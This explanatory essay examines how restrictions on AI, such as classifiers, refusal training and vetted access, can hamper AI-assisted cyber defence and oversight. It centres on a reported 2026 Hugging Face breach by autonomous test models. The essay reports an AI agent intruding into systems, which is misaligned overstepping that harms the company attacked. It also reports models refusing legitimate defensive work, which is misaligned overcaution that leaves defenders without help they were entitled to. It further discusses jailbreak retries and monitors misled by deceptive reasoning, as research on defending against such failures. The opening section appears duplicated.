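# How restrictions on AI capabilities can also disable AI-assisted oversight and verification

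## Restrictions on AI and the oversight work that relies on AI

A capability restriction is any rule, filter or training choice that limits what an AI system can do or who may use it. Developers and governments impose these restrictions because advanced models can help people break into networks or make biological weapons, and because nobody is sure they can keep control of the most capable systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, multiple developers report that their own tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyberattacks.

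The people who guard against these dangers increasingly use AI themselves. Some defend ordinary software. Others do oversight or verification. Oversight means watching, testing and correcting AI systems and the people who build or use them. Verification means using evidence to check whether a system is what its developer says it is, or whether a company or state keeps its promises. A restriction aimed at attackers can affect all of this work. Whether it does, and for how long, depends a good deal on which stage of building or running a model it applies to.

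### Hosted and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets people use the model over the internet. It can filter inputs and outputs, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. If a developer instead publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run and change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that publication is irreversible, because nobody can recall downloaded copies or make their owners install an update, whereas a host can roll out a fix to every user at once.

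The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by 3 to 12 months. A limit on a hosted model therefore affects only the people who keep using that model. An attacker can switch to a slightly older open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A defender can also switch, but only with their employer's permission and the hardware to run the model.

### Where a restriction can act

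The earliest point at which governments can restrict AI is computing power, because training an advanced model takes great numbers of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares these chips to uranium and argues that they are convenient to regulate because officials can detect them, withhold them and count them, and because the supply chain has only a few bottlenecks. Governments mostly restrict chips through export controls, which are laws requiring a licence before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) urges Congress to tighten the controls on chips and on the machines that make them. Such controls are imprecise, since the same chips can train a model that fixes code and a model that attacks it. A government can repeal the controls in a day, but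 a laboratory that went without chips would still have to buy them and train its models.

Developers can also restrict a model by filtering its training data. Removing virology papers, for example, means the model learns less that could help someone make a pathogen. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. That makes filtering the most durable protection for open-weight models. It also makes the restriction hard to reverse for legitimate users, who must train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering is also imprecise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

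Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, by rewarding answers that human raters approve of and training the model on attempts to trick it. But a model has only the text of a request to go on. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students sent to three models while defending live networks at a sanctioned American competition. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others, perhaps because people who try to trick models say the same thing. The models date from 2024 and the count of refusals includes vague answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. But the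 problem remains, because attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary. The developer has to retrain a model to correct these refusals, though any competent user can do this with an open-weight model.

A safety classifier is easier to adjust. It is a smaller AI system that inspects requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. On a hosted service, it runs on the host's servers, where the host can change its settings for everyone at once. The main setting is a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more attacks but also more innocent users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes choosing thresholds that catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives under a fixed ceiling. That system raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a check that takes little compute on every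 exchange, backs it with a second, larger classifier, and refuses 0.05% of traffic, or one request in 2,000. That is a low average across all users, but the rate could be far higher for a malware analyst, whose work consists largely of requests that look dangerous. The host can soften a block with a fallback, which sends the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. If the model's weights are published, whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out.

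Access rules apply to users rather than to individual requests. The host, or a government pressuring the host, decides who gets an account and what it can do. Sometimes this is done through vetted access, which gives checked users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. In principle, only checks on users can distinguish a hospital's security team from an attacker asking the same question. In practice, vetting favours organisations that are skilled at meeting its requirements. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises concerns about water utilities, schools and health facilities, which are attractive targets with little money for security. Hosts also close accounts for suspicious behaviour, and a safety researcher's attempts to break a model look suspicious. Reopening an account is quick, but vetting a new applicant takes longer.

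Law can back restrictions at any of these points, and it can also directly forbid a use of AI or a kind of research. Legislators, regulators and courts control it. They write in general categories, long before they know which researchers or companies will fall within them, and adding an exception they forgot may require an amendment. Agencies can issue and lift orders much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Not all AI law restricts capability. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents.

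### Protective work that uses AI

Cyber defence is the most developed use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

In automated auditing, AI agents search another model for hidden goals, flaws or bad behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and set an investigator agent to question each one and identify the hidden behaviour.

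Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to learn why it acts as it does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines a system in which a research agent studies each component of a circuit (the parts of a model that together perform one task) and describes what that component does, a job that used to take several researchers a long time. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found such agents' explanations useful, but no underlying model was consistently best, and reliability depended on how well the agent designed and ran its own checks.

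The last kind is monitoring, either of AI agents at work or of compliance with rules. For example, a model may read a coding agent's written reasoning and pass alarming cases to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this work is delegated because agents act too fast and in too great a volume for the human who is legally responsible for them to keep up. Some compliance checks would not need a language model, because chips with suitable hardware could attest who is running what, where and how much. But an inspector who wants to know how the declared model behaves has to audit it, and auditing uses AI.

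### Why one skill serves both sides

A tool or skill is dual-use if it serves both attack and defence. Finding software flaws is a clear example. In the procedure of Carlini and colleagues, the model reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report with a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that the flaw can do harm. Defenders and attackers both want these results, and their work diverges only afterwards, when defenders write a patch and attackers build a weapon. A filter that blocks the search therefore stops both groups, while one that blocks only the exploit may still stop defenders from proving that the flaw is real.

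For a while, finding software flaws and exploiting them seemed to be separable skills. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws, but in several hundred attempts it turned the ones it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice. In the same test, its successor, Mythos Preview, did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained the model to write exploits. The gain came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

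When fuzzers, which feed a program random input and watch for crashes, first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers. They did, but they are now standard tools for defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become standard defensive tools eventually too. They also concede that attackers could benefit first if laboratories release such models carelessly. I think this second prediction is better supported, because over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched when they wrote.

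## Restrictions on AI and the oversight work that relies on AI

A capability restriction is any rule, filter or training choice that limits what an AI system can do or who may use it. Developers and governments impose them because advanced models can help people break into networks or make biological weapons, and because nobody is sure they can keep control of the most capable systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, multiple developers report that their own tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyberattacks.

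The people who guard against these dangers increasingly use AI themselves. Some defend ordinary software. Others do oversight, which means watching, testing and correcting AI systems and the people who build or use them. Still others do verification, which means using evidence to check whether a system is what its developer says it is, or whether a company or state keeps its promises. A restriction aimed at attackers can also hinder all of this work. Whether it does, and for how long, depends a good deal on which stage of building or running a model it restricts.

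### Hosted and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets people use the model over the internet, so it can filter inputs and outputs, close accounts or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run and change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that publication is irreversible. A host can roll out a fix to every user at once, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded or make their owners install an update.

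According to the Singapore Consensus, open-weight models trail the best hosted models by an estimated 3 to 12 months. A restriction on a hosted model therefore affects only the people who keep using it. An attacker can switch to a somewhat less capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A defender can also switch if their employer allows it and they have the hardware.

### Where a restriction can act

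The earliest point at which governments can restrict AI is computing power. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why chips are convenient to control: officials can detect them, withhold them and count them, and their supply chain has a few key bottlenecks. Governments can restrict chips through export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) urges Congress to tighten the controls on chips and on the machines that make them. Such controls are imprecise, since the same chips can train a model that fixes code and a model that attacks it. Even after a government repeals the controls, which it can do in a day, a laboratory that went without chips still has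 to buy them and do its training.

Developers can also restrict a model by filtering its training data. If they remove papers on virology, for example, the model learns less that could help someone make a pathogen. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. This durability makes filtering attractive for open-weight models, but it also makes the restriction hard to reverse, because anyone with a legitimate need for the missing knowledge must train it back in. Filtering is also imprecise, as it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

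Developers also train models to refuse, by rewarding answers that human raters approve of and by rehearsing the model against attempts to trick it. But a model has little besides the text of a request to judge it by. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students sent to three models while defending live networks at a sanctioned American competition. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when the student claimed to be authorised (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because people who try to trick models make the same claim. The models date from 2024 and the count includes vague answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The difficulty remains,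 however, because attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary. The developer has to retrain a model to correct a refusal habit, though a competent user can train the habit out of an open-weight model.

A safety classifier is easier to adjust. It is a smaller AI system that inspects requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous, and on a hosted service the host can change its settings for everyone at once. The main setting is a threshold, and a stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes choosing thresholds that catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives under a fixed ceiling. That system raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a check that takes little compute on every exchange, backs it with a second,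 larger classifier, and refuses 0.05% of requests. That low rate is an average over all users, and it could be far higher for a malware analyst, most of whose requests look dangerous. The host can soften a block with a fallback, which sends the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. If a model's weights are published, the classifier offers no protection, because whoever runs the model can leave it out.

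Access rules distinguish between users rather than between requests. The host, or a government putting pressure on the host, decides who gets an account and what it can do. This sometimes involves vetted access, which gives users who pass checks a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. In principle, such rules can separate a hospital's security team from an attacker asking the same question. In practice, vetting favours organisations that are good at getting through it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises concerns about water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities, which are attractive targets with little money for security. Hosts also close accounts for suspicious behaviour, and a safety researcher's attempts to break a model look suspicious. A host can reopen an account quickly, but vetting a new applicant takes longer.

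Law can back restrictions at any of these points, and it can also directly forbid a use of AI or a kind of research. Legislators, regulators and courts control it. They write in general categories, often before they know which researchers or companies those categories will cover, and adding an exception they forgot may require an amendment. Agencies can issue and lift orders much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Not all AI law restricts capability. California's SB 53, for example, requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks.

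### Protective work that uses AI

In cyber defence, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

In automated auditing, AI agents search another model for hidden goals, flaws or bad behaviour. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours and an investigator agent that questions a model over many turns and then predicts its hidden behaviour.

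Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to learn why it acts as it does, and much of it used to be slow manual work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines a system in which a research agent studies each component of a circuit (the parts of a model that together perform one task) and describes its function. This typically took several researchers a long time. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents' explanations were useful, but no underlying model was consistently best, and reliability depended on how well the agent designed and ran its own checks.

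Oversight also includes monitoring AI agents at work and monitoring compliance with rules. A monitoring model may, for instance, read a coding agent's written reasoning and pass the alarming cases to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this work is delegated because agents act too fast and in too great a volume for the human who is legally responsible for them to monitor. Some compliance checks need no language model, since suitably equipped chips could attest who is running what, where and how much. But an inspector who wants to know how the declared model behaves has to audit it, and auditing uses AI.

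### Why one skill serves both sides

A tool or skill is dual-use if it serves both attack and defence. The clearest example is finding software flaws. In the procedure of Carlini and colleagues, the model reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might lie, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report with a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that the flaw can do harm. Defenders and attackers both want these results, which a defender uses to write a patch and an attacker uses to build a weapon. A filter that blocks the search for flaws therefore stops both of them, and even one that blocks only the exploit may stop the defender from proving that the flaw is real.

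For a while, finding software flaws and exploiting them seemed to be separable skills. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws, but in several hundred attempts it turned the ones it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice. In the same test, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to write exploits. The gain came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. This complicates differential technology development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

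Fuzzers, which feed a program random input and watch for crashes, raised similar fears when they first came into wide use. They did help attackers, but they are now standard tools for defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way eventually, though they concede that attackers could gain first if laboratories release such models carelessly. Their own findings support this concern. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, and by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit. They also report that over 99% of the flaws the team had found were still unpatched.

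A restriction can therefore be worth having even if it only delays attackers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) criticises reliance on model restrictions but grants that they do delay attackers. In its tests, a model scored nine out of nine with expert-built tooling around it and zero out of nine working autonomously. A supporter of restriction can fairly reply that the typical attacker has no such tooling. The paper answers that policy is mainly concerned with state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can use the tooling once someone publishes it. Both points seem right, and they concern different attackers.

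### Three kinds of damage to oversight

Restrictions most obviously harm oversight by taking away the AI tools it relies on. A host may withdraw the model, a classifier may block the request, or a law may forbid the test. In security, *Asymmetry by Design* calls the resulting danger an "offensive overhang", in which attackers steal or build a strong model, or adapt an open-weight one, while defenders have nothing comparable.

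An oversight tool may also keep working but be weaker than the system it monitors. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues in which weaker AI systems supervised stronger ones. Success fell below 52% when the supervised system was 400 Elo points ahead. (Elo is the rating scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points behind is expected to score about one point in eleven.) Such ratings are a rough measure of general ability, so the exact figure matters less than the finding that oversight gets worse as the gap grows. Restrictions can create such a gap. Developers use their most capable models internally first, so an outside auditor who gets only the public version, or a fallback, has a weaker model than the developer does.

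A restriction that limits both the overseeing AI and the AI it watches need not widen the capability gap between them, which is part of the case for restraint. Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically improve safety work but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. Restraint could keep developers there longer, though Carlsmith doubts that anyone can count on the sweet spot, especially for long.

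The third possibility is that the tool runs but nobody can trust its output, which can be harder to notice than a missing tool. Part of this problem exists without restrictions. The Singapore Consensus lists as a core research gap that no one has verified the alignment of the AI systems that oversee other AI. But restrictions can add to the problem. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent that meets a refusal halfway through a job may leave a machine exposed and still report the task complete. Training can also make monitoring less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, the model can learn to mislead, and the monitor that reads the reasoning loses its evidence.

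Assessing a restriction on AI requires knowing what it limited and at which point, which protective work it stopped or made worse, and whether it held back attackers and reckless developers or mostly people who follow rules. It also requires knowing what, if anything, repaired the damage, such as a new threshold, an exemption, a different model, or a change in the law. Evidence about attackers is the hardest to get because those who give up seldom leave a record, while blocked defenders complain in public.

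## Safety filters that blocked defenders: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its internal systems. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the intruder was a set of OpenAI models under test. When Hugging Face staff asked some of the most capable hosted models to help work out what the intruder had done, safety filters blocked much of the work.

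### The investigation

Hugging Face was already using a language model to watch for attacks. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model sorts through security telemetry (the running record of what machines and accounts are doing) to separate real signals from daily noise. Several of these signals together exposed the break-in, though later than they might have. The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that the alerts stayed at too low a priority and were not connected to one another while the attack was running.

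The staff then had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Most of the intruder's actions had failed, and some were decoys, so reading the log by hand was impractical. They used AI agents to rebuild the order of events, list the traces the attacker had left, work out which credentials it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

The defenders first tried hosted models, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' filters blocked these requests. The first disclosure did not name the models, but the July timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini quotes it. According to noze, their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

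So the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With AI agents doing the analysis, the team finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company. The team was lucky that the model was available, since ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* dates its release to 16 June, less than four weeks before the attack ended.

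How much the refusals cost is unclear. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, writes that the change of model delayed the response, but Hugging Face gives no figure for lost time and does not report that the refusals let the intruder take anything more. It also draws a modest lesson. Defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". (OpenAI later gave the company vetted access to its models.)

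The attack itself also supports the case for safeguards. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the system-level guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. At least one of the models under test was running without the standard filters. Filters similar to those that hampered the investigators might have exposed the intruder if OpenAI had used them in the test.

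### Security teams without a second model

Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. Most security teams have neither the hardware nor the staff to do the same. Every time a model refuses a request during a live incident, their analysts have to go back to doing the work by hand, which Cisco Talos calls a "safety penalty."

Talos advises teams to start by measuring how often their models refuse. They can then host a model themselves, or rent machines from a provider that adds no filters. Another option is a gateway that detects refusals and passes those prompts to a less restricted model. Talos also suggests that an industry could pay for and govern a shared model. But buying the chips to host a model can take months, and unfiltered rented capacity is often scarce. A gateway leaves the team with two systems to maintain, and in an attack on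 a whole sector, every member would need the shared model at once.

Talos goes further and argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap that used to make refusals worth tolerating. Hugging Face's experience supports this for reading logs, but the claim is more doubtful for finding software flaws. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) relays Anthropic's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found for a security firm had escaped every other frontier model the firm tested. A team that relies only on an open-weight model may give up that advantage.

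### How Anthropic set Fable's filter

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public in June 2026 with strong safety classifiers, and gave Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. The classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four classes, which Anthropic sets out in its description of the safeguards:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
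|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until better checks on users exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

Hugging Face was doing work from the last row of the table, so at least some of the blocks it met were false positives by Anthropic's definitions. They probably happened because the log was full of material from the first two rows, and an attacker's commands give a classifier little evidence that the person submitting them is the victim.

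Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the filter misses fewer harmful ones. The margin also limits the harm from many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow, and a user who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material in the margin that was probably harmless anyway.

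For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users, but did so in order to offer the model's other abilities to everyone. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had an additional classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, so the filter was probably near its strictest when Hugging Face ran into it.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered instead. The average could be this low even if the filter interrupted every session about security. If one session in fifty concerned security, interrupting all of them would add only two percentage points.

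Outside tests found much higher rates on some kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, lists several results. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable fell back on about 35%. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's, since test questions are harder and more technical than everyday use, but they suggest that specialists met the filter far more often than the average user.

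Practitioners noticed this immediately. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable rerouted routine incident-response and forensic tasks. In iFeng's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report on the complaints, the researcher Matt Suiche says, for example, that merely asking for secure code could trigger the fallback. He still thought it better to start with strict guardrails and loosen them later than to start with ones that were too loose.

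According to the DeepLearning.AI article, customers who used Fable through its API got an outright refusal when a request was blocked, unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus. Hugging Face had trouble with Opus as well, so the fallback might not have helped much.

### The arithmetic of a stricter filter

A hypothetical example shows why filters can produce many false positives. Suppose a host receives 1,000,000 requests about security, each from a different person, and 1,000 of them are malicious. The host can choose between two filter settings. The looser one catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones. The stricter one catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 15%.

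| Setting | Attackers stopped | Attackers let through | Defenders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |
| Stricter | 999 | 1 | 149,850 |
| Difference | 9 more | 9 fewer | 99,900 more |

Even the looser filter blocks about 50 defenders for every attacker, because defenders are so much more numerous. Switching to the stricter one blocks another 11,100 defenders for each additional attacker stopped.

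Whether that is too many wrongful blocks depends on how much of defenders' time they waste and how much harm the filter prevents. If each one delays a defender by ten minutes, 11,100 of them waste 1,850 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Stopping a request that would have led to ransomware in a hospital is easily worth that time, but stopping one that an open-weight model would have answered just as well is worth almost nothing. Anthropic's rules for Fable reflect this difference. They aim to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing much of the searching that those models can already do.

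The result also depends on how rare attackers are. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious instead of 1,000, the stricter setting would block 1,100 extra defenders for each extra attacker. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers make such judgements explicit in their refusal policies. They would rate each kind of request on how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much the request helps defence, how often legitimate users are likely to make it, and how technically complex it is. A classifier could then treat malware analysis, which defenders need constantly, differently from a request with few legitimate uses.

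### Attackers who try again

The table counts only one attempt per attacker. Real attackers can reword a request and resubmit it, which is the best argument for a strict filter. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 400 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance falls to 33%. The stricter setting therefore makes a much larger difference against persistent attackers than the nine extra attackers blocked in the table suggest.

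Attempts are not really independent, because attackers learn from failures and can reuse a trick that works. Still, the calculation resembles the way Anthropic tests its safeguards. In one internal evaluation, an automated attacker tries to get a short offensive task done over 400 turns, and restarts or rewinds the conversation whenever the filter blocks it. Anthropic doubts that it can prevent every jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

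Defenders also make many requests. An investigation that takes 20 separate requests has a 64% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once if the error rate is 5%, and a 96% chance if it is 15%. A person can rephrase a blocked request and carry on, but an honest user who keeps doing so may start to look like an attacker. An automated agent may stop. If the material itself triggers the block, as Hugging Face's log did, rewording the question may not help.

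The retry argument also assumes the attacker needs this particular model. The argument is strong for abilities that only the best hosted models have, but weak for tasks GLM-5.2 can do, such as log analysis. Falling back to a weaker model creates another problem, since attackers get that model too. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, the September update, ran on the fallback model.

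### How often models refuse defenders

Hugging Face's experience is one case, but not the only one. In the letter that opens The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the writer mentions that their team had recently had "our own version" of it. The largest body of evidence on how often filters block real defensive work is the study of student defenders by Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI.

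Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusal rates were higher for some of the most urgent work, including system hardening (closing off weak points in a machine's configuration) at 43.8%, malware analysis at 34.3% and incident response at 18.9%. The models also refused more often when a prompt used attack vocabulary or claimed authorisation, and they refused 50% of the prompts that did both.

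The researchers recorded no refusals for log analysis, the work Hugging Face needed, but their sorting method may have hidden some. They sorted prompts by keyword and put each one in the first category that matched, and log analysis came last on their list. A student's request for help with a log would therefore have been counted in another category if it mentioned malware, an exploit or a breach.

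The researchers also measured refusals roughly, by searching the responses for set phrases such as "could be used for". A helpful answer can contain that phrase, especially if it explains an exploit, so the method may exaggerate the effect of attack vocabulary. In a sample of 200 responses checked by hand, the search flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers flagged only 35%. The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

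That conclusion does not quite follow, because the sample cannot have been typical. Half of the checked responses were flagged, compared with 12.2% of the whole dataset. The search agreed with the human readers 80% of the time, which implies that it wrongly flagged 35 of the 200 responses and missed 5 real refusals. If those error rates hold in the full dataset, where unflagged responses outnumber flagged ones by seven to one, the two kinds of error nearly cancel and the true refusal rate is still about 12%. Many individual labels would still be wrong, so comparisons between small groups of prompts are less reliable than the total.

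The vocabulary gap may not mean that attack words themselves cause refusals. The paper describes the prompts with and without attack words as "semantically equivalent", but students wrote them for different purposes. One asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network every five seconds, which a cautious model might refuse however the request was worded. In the paper's own analysis, a statistical model that used the overall meaning of a prompt predicted refusals much better than one that used only attack words and claims of authorisation. The first scored 0.827 and the second 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

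The closest the researchers came to an experiment was rewriting prompts to remove claims of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side). Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the researchers do not report rerunning the original prompts. Models often answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so chance could account for part of the fall.

Newer models seem much less prone to refusing outright. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on 150 questions from a public security forum. When asked directly, the models answered nearly all the harmless questions. On 50 ambiguous questions, where a cautious expert might hold something back, the models complied fully in 75.3% of cases and gave partial help in another 19%. They refused only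 9 times in 400. In another 14 cases, the provider blocked the request before the model could answer. Ten of those blocks affected GPT-5.6 Sol, a fifth of the ambiguous questions put to that model.

These results suggest that the main obstacle for defenders has moved from the model's training to the filters around it. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic says has no safeguards that block cyber requests, complied fully with 47 of the 50 ambiguous questions. But Yang and colleagues did not test Fable, and a short forum question is a much easier case than thousands of lines of attack commands.

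Without such filters, models may refuse far too few harmful requests. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of eight frontier models, tested as agents, almost never refused offensive tasks against websites. A developer who relied on training alone to stop attackers would have blocked hardly any of them, though few defenders would have been blocked either.

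The filters can also affect people who are not doing security work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. paddo found that Anthropic, in a footnote to its results, attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards, even though the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

### Rewriting the biology classifier

If the host only moves the classifier's threshold, as in the arithmetic above, it can't catch more attackers without blocking more defenders. A classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones can block fewer defenders without letting more attackers through. Anthropic's work on biology gives some idea of how much room there was for improvement.

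Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company feared the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to release the model with a crude filter and refine it afterwards.

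The revision came on 7 August, about two months after the launch. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

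A large majority of the original fallbacks were avoidable, at least once Anthropic had spent several weeks on the problem. But the 85% figure counts fallbacks of every kind, and part of the drop came from allowing more requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no catch rate for either version in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened protection. The easiest false positives to remove came from people whose questions looked least like an expert's. Fable continued to fall back for virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

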